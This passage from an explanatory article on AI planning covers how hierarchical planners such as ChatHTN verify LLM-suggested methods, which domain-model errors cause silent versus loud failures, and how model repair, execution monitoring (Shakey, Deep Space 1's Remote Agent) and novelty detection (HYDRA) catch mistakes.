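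ChatHTN catches this by adding a verifier task after every decomposition. The verifier is an action that changes nothing and whose preconditions are the compound task's intended effects. After planeTransport, it requires the package to be at the second airport. If the package is still on the plane, the verifier cannot run, and the planner returns ∅ for that attempt and backtracks.

Ordinary hierarchical planners have no such check because their compound tasks have no stated effects. A task such as flying a package is defined only by its methods, so the planner has nothing to compare the outcome with. If the methods are wrong, the planner can return a plan that doesn't achieve what the user wanted. Georgievski and Aiello report that SHOP was disqualified from an international planning competition in 2000 because its poorly written domain knowledge produced plans that did not solve the problems.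 SHOP did not stop because it had found applicable methods at every step.

Muñoz-Avila had encountered a version of this problem in 2008, when he and other colleagues were building a system that learned methods from traces, which are records of successful plans. Methods learned from a single trace always gave correct plans, but as the system learned from more traces, the methods interacted in unexpected ways and some of the resulting plans did not accomplish the task. The researchers introduced verifier tasks to catch these faulty plans. To their surprise, the same problem arose in ChatHTN when ChatGPT's suggestions were mixed with hand-written methods that had worked correctly on their own, so ChatHTN verifies the hand-written decompositions as well.

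With these checks, any plan that ChatHTN returns achieves the stated effects of its tasks, but only according to the planner's own description of the world. If an action is described incorrectly, the plan can still fail.

### Testing ChatHTN

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested the system on package delivery, a household robot that cleans and organises rooms, and a drone that searches for survivors. They used one problem in each domain, designed to involve every task. They first ran each problem with the full set of methods, then made it unsolvable by removing a necessary condition. In the remaining tests, they restored the condition and removed either a single method or all the methods for one task. Because ChatGPT's answers vary, they allowed up to five attempts at each test.

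| Domain | All methods present | Unsolvable problem | Tests with methods removed: solved on first attempt | Solved on a later attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | Solved, no queries | No plan, 4 queries | 7 of 11 | 4 |
| Household robot | Solved, no queries | No plan, 3 queries | 14 of 14 | 0 |
| Search and rescue | Solved, no queries | No plan, 4 queries | 14 of 15 | 1 |

ChatHTN eventually solved all 40 tests with methods removed, but the language model was less useful than this suggests. In eight tests, the planner never called ChatGPT, because the missing method covered only a special case, such as a task that was already complete. The hardest tests removed methods for the top-level delivery task. ChatHTN needed four attempts when all of that task's methods were removed, and all five attempts when only the second method was removed.

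Those repeated attempts show that ChatHTN can also return ∅ because ChatGPT happened to give a bad answer. On each failed attempt, ChatHTN reported no plan for a problem that it could solve. A user who ran it only once and got ∅ could not have told whether the delivery was impossible.

For the unsolvable problems, which are the most relevant to failing loudly, ChatGPT still produced sequences of actions, and the planner's checks rejected them. Three problems are too few to estimate how often this would work, but the experiment isn't the only evidence, because the verifier tasks rule out any plan that misses the stated effects. The tests provide much less evidence of how well ChatHTN would fill gaps in a large, realistic set of methods. They used GPT-4-turbo, an older model, and a stronger one might need fewer attempts.

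### Learning new methods from the gaps

The original ChatHTN uses each successful answer from ChatGPT only once. If a drone's planner has no method for rescuing a survivor, it queries ChatGPT about the first survivor and then again about the second. Follow-up work from November 2025 lets the planner turn the first answer into a reusable method.

Once the verifier accepts ChatGPT's sequence, the system uses goal regression to work out the conditions under which that sequence would succeed again. Goal regression starts from the intended effects and moves backwards through the actions. At each action, it removes the conditions the action brings about and adds those the action requires.

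For a flight, the intended effect is that the package is at the second airport. Unloading achieves this, but it requires the package to be on the plane and the plane to be at the second airport. Flying gets the plane there if it starts at the first airport. Loading puts the package on the plane if both are at the first airport. The remaining conditions are therefore that the package and the plane are both at the first airport. The system then replaces the particular package, plane and airports with variables so the method works for others too.

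The learned method has explicit preconditions, just like a hand-written one, so the planner can find that it does not apply. A faulty answer from ChatGPT doesn't become a method, because learning happens only after the verifier has accepted the sequence.

The researchers tested this on package delivery and search and rescue, using ten random problems in each. They removed one method at a time and ran every problem three times, deleting whatever the system had learned after each run. Learning consistently reduced the number of calls to ChatGPT, and the system solved at least as many problems as it did without learning, sometimes more. The researchers attribute the extra successes to fewer calls, since ChatGPT can make a mistake on each one. With or without learning, the system still failed on some problems. Success rates were particularly low when the missing method was for the top-level task,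 because ChatGPT then had to produce the whole plan by itself, and successful plans ranged from about 20 actions to more than 70.

The learned methods are also narrower than the best hand-written ones. They contain only fixed sequences of actions, so the system can't learn a recursive method such as "rescue one survivor, then check again". A method learned from a location with two survivors rescues exactly two, so the system has to ask ChatGPT again at a location with three.

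## When does a planner return a valid plan that is wrong for the world?

ChatHTN's checks rely on a description of the world called a domain model. Every planner has one, and it lists the available actions with their preconditions and effects. If the domain model contains an error, a plan can pass every check and still fail once the truck sets off.

### What makes a plan valid

Planners usually represent a state as the set of facts that are true in it. Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, define an action by four lists. Its positive preconditions are facts that must be true beforehand, and its negative preconditions are facts that must be false. Its added effects are facts that become true, and its deleted effects are facts that stop being true. An action is applicable in a state s if s contains all of its positive preconditions and none of its negative ones.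 The action then produces a new state:

s′ = (s \ deleted facts) ∪ added facts

A plan is valid if each action is applicable in the state predicted from the actions before it, and the final state contains every goal fact.

A validator is a program that tests whether a plan meets this definition. A well-known one, VAL, takes a plan and two files written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language for planning models. The domain file describes the actions, and the problem file gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) describes VAL as assessing whether a plan is compatible with those two files. VAL has no other information about the world, so it can't detect that a file is inaccurate. Researchers call a planner sound if it returns only valid plans, so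 soundness is also relative to the model.

A validator's approval is therefore only as reliable as the files it checks the plan against. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) asked language models to write both files from an English description. A planner then searched for a plan, and VAL tested the plan against the original, correct files. On 100 block-stacking problems, the planner found a plan from GPT-4o's files in 64 cases, and 60 of those plans were correct. The 36 cases with no plan were loud failures, and the four incorrect plans were silent failures. If VAL had tested the plans against GPT-4o's own files, it should have approved all 64.

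### Which errors in a model are silent

Whether a modelling error causes a loud or a silent failure depends largely on whether it relaxes or restricts the model too much. Lin and colleagues draw this distinction and identify three forms of each kind of error.

| Error in the domain model | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | Driving does not require fuel | Bad plans get through |
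| Spurious added effect | Loading a parcel also fills the tank | Bad plans get through |
| Missing deleted effect | A truck that drives away also stays at the depot | Bad plans get through |
| Superfluous precondition | Driving requires daylight | Good plans disappear |
| Missing added effect | A truck that drives away never arrives | Good plans disappear |
| Spurious deleted effect | Loading a parcel empties the tank | Good plans disappear |

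This pattern follows from the definition of validity if all preconditions and goals are positive, because an extra true fact then cannot block an action or spoil a goal. If a model contains only relaxing errors, the state it predicts at each step of a plan that works in the world contains all the facts that are really true, and perhaps some that are not. Every precondition therefore holds, so the model accepts every plan that works, but it may also accept plans that fail.

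If the model contains only restricting errors, the predicted state never contains a fact that is false in the world. Any plan that is valid in the model will also work in the world, so these errors can never cause a silent failure. They can only make the planner miss plans that would have worked.

Real models can contain both kinds of error, and negative preconditions can reverse an error's usual consequence. Suppose that loading requires the truck not to be full, but the model doesn't record that the truck becomes full when the last parcel that fits is loaded. A missing added effect like this would normally make the planner miss good plans, but here it lets the planner return a plan that keeps loading a full truck.

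### One delivery with two faulty models

Suppose a truck and a parcel are at the depot, the truck's tank is empty, and the goal is to get the parcel to a customer's house. In the correct model, driving requires fuel and the truck can refuel at the depot. The plan is to refuel, load, drive and unload.

In the first faulty model, driving has no fuel condition. The planner finds a shorter plan: load, drive, unload.

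| After this step | Predicted state | World |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Truck and parcel at the depot | The same, with an empty tank |
| Load | Parcel on the truck, truck at the depot | The same |
| Drive | Parcel on the truck, truck at the house | Truck still at the depot |
| Unload | Parcel at the house | Parcel still at the depot |

The plan is valid at every step and would pass VAL. If the agent doesn't check where the truck is, it will report a delivery that never happened.

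In the second faulty model, driving requires fuel but lacks its main effect, the truck's arrival. The planner can refuel, load and drive, but driving deletes the fact that the truck is at the depot without adding a new location. Unloading at the house requires the truck to be there, and no action in the model can put it there. The planner therefore returns no plan, even though the real truck could have made the delivery.

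This second failure is loud, but it doesn't show which action is faulty. The same fault could go unnoticed if the depot had a delivery drone. The planner would return a plan that used the drone, the parcel would arrive, and the company would keep paying for drone flights without knowing that the truck could have made the trip.

### No list of preconditions is complete

An author can fix the first model by adding a fuel condition, but driving also requires a working engine, inflated tyres, a driver and an open road. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called the difficulty of listing every such condition the qualification problem. His 1980 paper on circumscription, a form of reasoning by default, uses the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. An author could add conditions until the rule was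 almost impossible to apply, and someone could still think of another.

A missing precondition is a relaxing error, so the qualification problem tends to make hand-written models fail silently. This is a serious problem for the claim that hand-written agents show where their competence ends.

The harm depends on how often the missing conditions matter. A delivery planner that doesn't account for fuel will soon strand a truck, but leaving out meteorite strikes will almost never matter. McCarthy's remedy was to let a program assume that nothing prevents an action unless it has information to the contrary. The program then doesn't have to check an endless list of conditions, but it gives no warning when the assumption is false.

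### What the planner does not know counts as false

A planner with a correct domain model can still produce a bad plan if its description of the current state is incomplete. Planners usually make the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact missing from the state as false. A related rule in logic programming, negation as failure, treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it.

A planner that treats unrecorded facts as false can fail loudly or silently. If a truck is at the depot but nobody has recorded it, the planner treats the truck as absent and may return no plan. If driving requires that the road is not closed, and nobody has recorded a closure, the planner treats the blocked road as open and sends the truck towards it. A missing record therefore tends to cause a loud failure when an action requires the missing fact to be true, and a silent one when it requires the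 fact to be false.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) explains that a PDDL goal lists only what must be true at the end and leaves everything else open. If the goal is to deliver one parcel, a plan that leaves another customer's parcel by the roadside is valid.

The closed-world assumption is least suitable for an agent that can see only part of its surroundings. In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, Gong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) deal with this by having a language model describe only what the agent has observed. A planner finds a plan for a nearby subgoal, such as opening a door, and the language model extends the description as the agent explores.

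The system revises its description of the world after two kinds of error. In a solver error, the planner finds no plan. In a simulation error, it finds a plan that fails in the simulated world, for instance because the agent tries to walk east through a closed door. These plans were valid under the description, so only the simulator's response exposes the error. With the o3-mini language model, the system succeeded in 86% of trials in a navigation game and 38% in a household simulator. A version that did not revise its description after errors succeeded in 49% and 3%. To correct the description, the language model needs informative messages, such as "Door is closed" rather than "nothing happened".

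### Expert systems outside their field

The rules in expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s could apply in situations their writers never meant them to cover. Douglas Lenat, who founded the Cyc project to give computers common-sense knowledge, used the example of a medical program that is asked about a rusty car. If the program asks whether there are spots on the body and what colour they are, truthful answers could lead it to diagnose measles. Its rules have conditions about spots but don't require the patient to be a living thing, because its writers had only living patients in mind.

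Lenat's car shows how such a mistake can happen, but not how often it did. McCarthy gave a more realistic case in a 1984 essay. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN, a program for treating bacterial infections, would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of diarrhoea long before the treatment ended. MYCIN had information about bacteria and drugs, but not about how a disease progresses. McCarthy expected a doctor to know that the diarrhoea needed emergency treatment, so the program relied on the doctor to catch the omission.

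Both cases resemble a planner with a missing precondition. The program had an applicable rule and used it, so nothing caused it to stop.

### Planning models written by language models

It is hard to measure how often hand-written models are wrong, because there is rarely a correct version to compare them with. Benchmarks for language models include reference versions, so researchers can count the generated files that look fine but describe the wrong problem.

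In Planetarium, a language model must write a problem file from a domain file and an English description. The three domains are stacking blocks, moving balls with a robot's grippers, and painting floor tiles. Different files can describe the same problem, so comparing their text could mark correct files wrong. Zuo and colleagues instead convert each file into a graph of objects and facts, add any goal facts that follow from those listed, and check whether the graphs match, ignoring differences in object names.

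Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% had correct syntax and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. Fewer than 6% would have failed loudly, while about 70% would have given the user a plan for a different problem. Some of those plans might still have worked, since a plan for a slightly different problem can also solve the intended one. Vyas and colleagues later tested 20 language models on 13,203 of the benchmark's problems. The best, LLaMA-3.1-405B, wrote equivalent files about 32% of the time. Correct syntax was a poor guide to correct meaning, since GPT-4o-mini had the highest score for syntax but one of the lowest for equivalence.

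Newer language models have almost closed this gap. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on samples of about 60 problems from Planetarium and a second benchmark. In the same three domains, between 93% and 100% of the models' final files were equivalent to the reference. The models still only had to write the problem file and were given a correct domain file.

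The same language models did worse on problems involving durations and quantities such as fuel. Between 93% and 100% of their final files passed all the automated checks, including a planner and VAL, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference. This comparison was much stricter. It required the same objects, facts, goal and quantity to optimise, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a file was wrong. But some files left out the quantity to optimise or gave the wrong one. A planner would then return a valid plan that saved time, say, when the user wanted to save fuel.

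Their system also sends error messages back to the language model for up to two rounds of repair. With the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, this raised the share of accepted files in three transport and satellite domains from 40.0% to 41.7%, but the share matching the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7%. On the problems with durations and quantities, acceptance rose from 35% to 50%, but none of the files matched the reference before or after repair. Revising a file until it passes the checks can stop the error messages without correcting the error.

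One of the checks was a critic, a second call to the language model that compared the file with the English description. When the researchers inspected 24 of GPT-4.1-mini's files by hand, the critic's verdict matched theirs on only 13. It rejected four of the seven unfaithful files, but also eight of the 17 faithful ones. The sample is small and the researchers chose it to cover different types of case, so it gives only a rough idea of the critic's reliability, but it suggests that a rejection was weak evidence that a file was unfaithful.

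### Errors in the actions themselves

Writing a domain file is harder, because the author has to work out what each action requires and changes. Missing preconditions come from this step. *TEXT2WORLD* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the names and short explanations of actions and facts in 101 test domains and asked them to supply the preconditions and effects. It scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed items that are right) with recall (the share of right items that the model found). The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored below 60% for both preconditions and effects without a chance to correct its errors. Most errors were omissions of essential preconditions or effects.

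A language model can easily leave out an action's effect when it works from an ordinary description. Huang and Zhang point out that a natural description of picking up a block would not mention that the robot's hand is no longer empty. If the model omits that effect, the planner can return a plan in which the robot picks up a second block while still holding the first. Huang and Zhang found that performance fell as descriptions became more natural.

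Language models were also poor at finding these errors. Hu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write domain files, then asked human annotators and a language model to check them independently for errors. The model's agreement with the annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.10, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

By 2026 language models were considerably better at a related task, repairing faulty planning domains. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) used 12 domains from planning competitions into which researchers had inserted random errors. The models received only the faulty domain file and had to infer what its author had meant from the names of actions and facts. GPT-4o, from 2024, had an F1 score of 0.38 for identifying the right corrections, while the best newer model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87.

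This is strong evidence of progress, but the task was easier in some ways than finding errors in a new model of an unfamiliar world. Random changes often produce obvious nonsense, and the original domains are public, so a language model may have seen correct versions in training. The method also depends on meaningful names. The researchers excluded one domain because its designers had deliberately used misleading names.

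### Repairing a model with plans that work and plans that fail

A more direct way to find errors is to test the model on plans whose outcomes people already know. A correct model should accept plans that work in the world, called positive plans, and reject plans that fail, called negative plans. A method by Lin, Grastien and Bercher (2023) used only positive plans, and the 2025 version added negative ones.

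The newer method searches for the smallest set of changes to preconditions and effects that makes every test plan come out right.

1. Run all the test plans on the model.
2. For each plan with the wrong result, list the changes that could correct it.
3. Choose the smallest set of changes that includes at least one from every list.
4. Apply the changes and run the tests again. If any still fail, add new lists and return to step 3.

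For each negative plan, the user must also say which action fails first. In the delivery example, the negative plan (load, drive, unload) fails at the second action because the tank is empty. The tool could make driving inapplicable at that point by requiring fuel, by requiring the truck to be at its destination already, or by making loading remove the truck from the depot. Adding the positive plan (refuel, load, drive, unload) rules out the last two changes, because they would make that plan fail too. The tool then adds the missing fuel condition.

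Without the negative plan, the tool would have found nothing to repair, because the relaxed model accepts every plan that works. Lin and colleagues confirmed this with three faulty models based on problems in robotics. In two of them, the errors excluded no good plans, and the earlier method found no repairs. The newer method, which also uses negative plans, corrected every error in all three.

An error that makes a problem unsolvable is loud, and a repair tool can start from the failure. Lin and colleagues describe a tool by Gragera and others that takes an unsolvable problem and adds missing effects until it has a solution. A relaxing error is silent because the planner still returns a plan, so repair can't begin until someone notices that the plan failed in the world or a simulator rejects it. In robotics, for example, a program that computes the arm's movements can report that the arm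 cannot reach an object.

### Errors that tests do not reach

A model can pass all its tests and still be wrong. Lin and colleagues also inserted random errors into 15 standard domains and measured how many their method repaired. Averaged over the domains, it fixed about 44% of the errors, compared with about 26% when it had only positive plans. The repaired models handled all the test plans correctly, even though most of the inserted errors remained. Some errors may not have affected any of the test plans. In other cases, several equally small repairs passed the tests and the method chose the wrong one.

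Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher's results show the opposite problem for language models. GLM 5.2's repairs were much closer to the true corrections than those of the search-based method, which had an F1 score of 0.49 on the same domains. But the models GLM 5.2 repaired passed only 82% of the tests on average, and only 6% on a domain based on a solitaire card game. Giving the language models the test plans raised the best average pass rate to 92%, which DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved. These figures come from a single run per domain. An engineer could run the test plans on a language model's repair and reject it if any test failed, but this would not detect errors that the tests don't cover.

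A finite set of plans can't express a rule about all plans, such as "no truck ever drives with an empty tank". In *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL to Express Which Solutions*, Sheng and Bercher propose repairing models to satisfy rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always, eventually or next. Engineers can also check such rules without repairing the model. In one case, researchers used the program Spin to test whether a planning model allowed plans that wasted a mission's resources.

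Checks of this kind can raise false alarms. They usually cover every possible goal, so they may report a harmful sequence of actions that no planner would choose because it doesn't achieve the goal at hand. *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) therefore proposes checking the model for one specific goal at a time.

Repair tools and formal rules can use only the facts that the model can represent. The repair tool can add or remove preconditions and effects, but it can't invent a new kind of fact. If the delivery model has no fact about weight, the tool can't add the truck's weight limit. It might satisfy the tests with an unrelated condition that happens to separate the good plans from the bad ones. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that if no such condition exists, the search never ends. The user then gets neither a repaired model nor a message that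 the model needs a new kind of fact.

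## Can a planning agent notice during execution that its model is wrong?

The delivery model that omits the fuel condition predicts that the truck will be at the customer's house after the drive, but the truck is still at the depot. If the agent checks the truck's position, it will find that the prediction was false and can stop before it records a delivery. The best defense of hand-written agents is that their models make predictions, so observation can expose an error that no check of the plan would have found.

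An execution monitor is a program that compares predictions with observations while a plan is running. The simplest kind compares the whole predicted state with the whole observed state after every action. Most of the differences it finds will be harmless, such as a truck the plan doesn't use being parked in a different bay, so designers have looked for ways to check only what matters to the plan.

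### Checking what the rest of the plan needs

In 1972, Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described an early solution used on Shakey, a mobile robot built at the Stanford Research Institute. Shakey's planner, STRIPS, stored each plan in a triangle table, and a second program, PLANEX, used the table to supervise the robot.

The table records which facts each action needs and whether the initial state or an earlier action supplies them. PLANEX can use it to work out a kernel for each point in the plan. The kernel is the set of facts that must already be true at that point for the remaining actions to succeed. It leaves out any fact that one of those actions will supply in time. The kernels for the plan to refuel, load, drive and unload are as follows.

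| Next action | Facts that must already be true |
|---|---|
| None, because the plan is complete | Parcel at the house |
| Unload | Parcel on the truck, truck at the house |
| Drive | Parcel on the truck, truck at the depot, fuel in the tank |
| Load | Parcel and truck at the depot, fuel in the tank |
| Refuel | Parcel and truck at the depot |

After each action, PLANEX looks for the kernel nearest the end of the plan whose facts all hold, and carries out the action that goes with it. If a worker loads the parcel while the truck is refuelling, PLANEX skips the loading step. If the parcel then falls off at the depot, PLANEX returns to that step. When no kernel holds, the planner must make a new plan.

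This works well when the model is right and something goes wrong by chance. With the faulty model, the plan has no refuelling step and the kernel for driving doesn't mention fuel. When the truck fails to move, the parcel is still on board and the kernel for driving still holds, so PLANEX orders the same drive again. Unless a programmer has limited the number of repeats, PLANEX can keep doing this indefinitely without raising an alarm.

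Agents that replan or repair their plans usually treat their model as accurate enough and attribute a failure to noise or a rare event, according to *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023). Such an agent can therefore notice that a plan is not going as expected without concluding that its model is wrong.

### Predicting a failure or waiting for one

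Monitors also differ in how early they respond. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) studies three programs that repair hierarchical plans after something unexpected happens.

| Program | What leads to a repair | How it repairs the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | Any difference between the predicted and observed states | Plans again from the beginning, keeping the actions already carried out as a fixed opening |
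| SHOPFixer | A difference that breaks a condition of a later action or method | Rebuilds the affected part of the plan |
| IPyHOPPER | An action that fails | Replans the task that produced the action, then simulates the remaining actions |

Suppose the truck has refuelled, but its tank leaks while workers load the parcel. The Rewrite algorithm replans because the fuel level differs from the prediction, and would do so even if the rest of the plan needed no fuel. SHOPFixer records causal links, which connect each condition to the action that supplies it. Before the truck sets off, SHOPFixer can follow the link from refuelling to driving and find that the drive will fail. IPyHOPPER doesn't record these links, so it starts repairing the plan only after the drive fails.

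The researchers tested the programs on 20 planning problems about Mars rovers, 20 about satellites and 30 about a factory filling orders (the Openstacks domain). They ran every problem 50 times, each time inserting one random disturbance into the plan, such as a decalibrated camera or a lost soil sample. A run counted as a success if the program returned a valid repaired plan within 300 seconds.

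SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER repaired every satellite plan, while Rewrite repaired between 60% and 85%. Rewrite's failures came from its strict definition of a repair, which requires that the domain's methods be able to produce the whole plan, including the actions already taken. In one case, an instrument lost its calibration after the satellite had calibrated it and pointed it at its target. The methods always follow a calibration with an observation, so they could not produce a plan that calibrated again before observing. The other two programs treated preparing the instrument as a failed task and repeated it.

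On the rover problems, SHOPFixer failed in 35 runs, IPyHOPPER in 97 and Rewrite in 99. (The success rates listed for individual problems imply about 27 failures for SHOPFixer and 75 for IPyHOPPER, but the order is the same.) Only three of SHOPFixer's failures and two of Rewrite's were timeouts, so when these programs failed, they had nearly always established that no repair of the kind they allow existed. IPyHOPPER timed out in 78 of its 97 failures, which leaves a user unsure whether the plan could be repaired. In Openstacks, SHOPFixer and Rewrite solved every problem, while IPyHOPPER timed out on some runs of nine problems.

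SHOPFixer's record of causal links was generally not worth the effort on simple problems, where IPyHOPPER was usually faster, but it was on harder ones. The experiment measured repair, but not how much damage an early warning prevents. The disturbances changed the state of the world and left the description of the actions correct, so the experiment tested how the planners handle unexpected changes in the world, not wrong models.

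Predicting failures from a model is most useful when the model is already right about what can go wrong. In the fuel example, SHOPFixer can warn about the leak only because the model links fuel to driving. If the model's author has left out the fuel condition, there is no link for the leak to break, and even a monitor that looks ahead will find nothing wrong until the truck fails to move.

### What a monitor cannot compare

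A comparison requires both a prediction and an observation. If the truck has no sensor for its position, the agent can only assume that the drive succeeded. If the truck leaks oil over a customer's driveway and the model doesn't include oil, the agent has no prediction to compare with what it observes. Some errors also show up too late to help. If the model leaves out a bridge's weight limit, the agent may not observe a mismatch until the bridge collapses.

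Adding sensors only partly solves the problem, because sensors fail too. Remote Agent, the NASA software that controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft during an experiment in May 1999, had a planner that turned goals into plans, an executive that turned the plans into commands, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone that worked out the state of the hardware. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues explain in *Remote Agent Experiment* (2000) that Livingstone tracked the commands and looked for a combination of component states whose models were consistent with the sensor readings. This let it infer the state of a part that no sensor measured directly.

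This worked on the faults that engineers simulated during the flight. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, the software restored a "failed" electronics unit by reactivating it, and in another test it correctly traced the problem to a faulty sensor rather than the device the sensor was measuring. The software was designed to try a quick remedy first, then make a new plan, and wait for help from Earth if the problem was too serious, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*.

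### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

The experiment's one serious failure happened differently. Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday 17 May and ran smoothly for most of a day. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team on the ground found that it had not given the expected command for the ion engine to stop thrusting. Bernard and colleagues write that plan execution appeared to be blocked, although telemetry indicated that the software was otherwise healthy. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), which carries JPL's statement from the time, adds that the component that issued commands had suspended operation while other parts kept running.

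People noticed the failure because they had an expectation about when the engine would stop. Operators can't know exactly when an autonomous spacecraft will act, so the team had generated a file of predicted events that listed the commands and actions to expect. The missing command signalled a failure, just as a missing "I AM ALIVE" message from one of Gray's modules does.

Livingstone was unlikely to catch this error because it modelled the spacecraft's hardware, and the mistake was in the software that should have ordered the engine to stop. The hardware was working, and the engine kept thrusting, as the model predicted it would without that order.

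The team left the software running while they collected diagnostic data, then halted the experiment from the ground at 4:10 p.m. By late afternoon they had found the cause. Two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) were each waiting for an event that only the other could provide. This deadlock required very unlikely timing. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that it had not happened in thousands of earlier opportunities on the ground or in over 300 hours of system-level testing.

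In 1997, Havelund and colleagues had found the same pattern of error elsewhere in the executive, in the part that checked whether the spacecraft was in its expected state. This monitor slept until something changed, and before going back to sleep it checked a counter for missed events. If a change arrived after that check but before the monitor was asleep, the signal had no effect, and the monitor slept through the inconsistency it was meant to detect. They found the error with Spin, which examines every possible order of events in a simplified model of the code. An execution monitor can itself fail silently, so someone has to check it separately.

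Mismatches are also easier to notice than to interpret. Early in the flight, a ground display showed the planner abandoning many more partial plans than it had in an apparently identical rehearsal. The team was alarmed, but the cause was only that the spacecraft had a different file of asteroid targets, which was harmless.

A second run on Friday 21 May completed the remaining objectives but exposed another weakness. A message with a critical reading was lost before it reached Remote Agent, and the software's estimate of the engine's state became wrong. Resending the readings at regular intervals would have avoided the problem, and the team already knew about the vulnerability. The error proved harmless, but it shows how an agent can draw the wrong conclusion by comparing its predictions with an out-of-date observation.

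### Deciding that the model is wrong

HYDRA, the system that Mohan and colleagues developed, is designed to conclude that its model no longer fits the world. It plans with PDDL+, an extension of PDDL that can describe continuous processes such as a ball in flight. After carrying out a plan, it simulates the same plan in its model and calculates how far the two sequences of states differ:

C = (1/|τ|) Σᵢ γⁱ · ‖observed stateᵢ − predicted stateᵢ‖

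Here |τ| is the length of the observed sequence, the double bars measure the distance between two states, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Small errors from sensors and rounding accumulate, making later states differ more even when nothing has changed, so the discount gives later differences less weight. With a γ of 0.9, for example, a difference after ten steps counts for about 35% of its size. The discount also gives less weight to a real change whose effects appear late.

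A perfect model would score zero in an unchanged world, but real scores are never zero, so HYDRA ignores scores below a threshold. Its designers adapted the score and the threshold to each of three test worlds.

| Test world | What the score measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole++, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart | Distance between predicted and observed states | 0.009 |
| Science Birds, a version of the game Angry Birds | 50 points for each pig whose survival was wrongly predicted, plus the error in the bird's maximum height | 10 |
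| PogoStick, a crafting task in Minecraft | Difference in the number of objects, plus weighted differences in other properties | 2 |

The designers could set a low threshold for CartPole++ because their model of the cart and pole was fairly accurate. The Science Birds model was less accurate, so they set a high threshold to allow for its errors. They chose the thresholds by examining scores from unchanged games, and had to balance false alarms against missed changes. The less accurate a designer's model is, the larger a change must be before the agent can distinguish it from the model's ordinary errors.

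In Science Birds, a single pig that survives against the prediction adds 50 points to the inconsistency score, five times the threshold. HYDRA therefore waits until the score has been too high in more than three consecutive games, so it can't report a change in the game's physics before the fourth. The same requirement applies to a second monitor, a neural network that predicts the points each shot will earn. This delay is acceptable in a video game, but a delivery company might not want four trucks stranded before it learns that the model is wrong.

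HYDRA reports a novelty as soon as it detects an unfamiliar object. In Science Birds, it does this when the confidence of a learned object classifier falls below 0.65. Mohan and colleagues tested it on six types of level with new objects, ten times each, and report 100% accuracy. However, they also describe a new orange bird that the classifier confidently labelled as a familiar red one, so HYDRA reported nothing, though it could still play the game. Critics find the same weakness, confident misclassification, in learned policies.

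After HYDRA detects a change, it makes small adjustments to numbers in its model, such as the strength of gravity, until the simulated plan matches the observations closely enough. An engineer can then see specifically what changed in the model. The designers decide in advance which numbers HYDRA may adjust, and for complex worlds they restrict it to changing one at a time. In their experiments, they also assumed that at most one change occurs, between games, and that it then persists. If a change persists, the agent can reasonably wait for repeated evidence, but a brief or intermittent fault could disappear before the agent has gathered enough.

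### Planning and learned agents facing the same changes

HYDRA belongs to a line of research that DARPA, the US defence research agency, promoted through its SAIL-ON programme. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) explains that the programme aimed to develop AI systems that respond well to situations that violate the assumptions in their models. The programme's evaluations are a good place to look for evidence that planners notice changes better than learned agents do.

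*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports one such test, in which an independent evaluator compared a planning agent with other teams' entries in *Monopoly*. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three simple computer opponents. The evaluator changed something during one game and kept the change for the rest. The nine kinds of change fell into three groups, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version.

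The planning agent's detection accuracy ranged from 32% to 90% and averaged about 56%. The best competitor's ranged from 3% to 90% and averaged about 32%. The planning agent, which was hand-written and had a monitor, matched or beat the best competitor on all nine changes, but its accuracy was low on many of them. These figures don't separate missed changes from false alarms or show how many games passed before an agent noticed a change.

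Noticing a change also did not guarantee a good response. The planning agent won 76% of its four-player games when nothing changed; equally good agents would each win 25%. On one of the hard changes, its detection accuracy was twice the best competitor's (48% against 24%), but it won only 29% of its games while the competitor won 43%. Missing a change can be harmless if the agent's usual strategy still works. On another hard change, the planning agent's detection accuracy was only 32%, but it won 82% of its games, more than when nothing had changed.

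The *Monopoly* results identify the rival only as the "best competitor", so they can't show whether planners detect changes better than learned policies. Mohan and colleagues address that comparison more directly, arguing that a change in the world's dynamics can make a trained policy ineffective, and that such a policy needs many more interactions to recover than a planner that can repair part of its model. In support, Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023) report that their model-repairing agent adapted "very quickly" to one class of changes in CartPole, a standard test for reinforcement learning.

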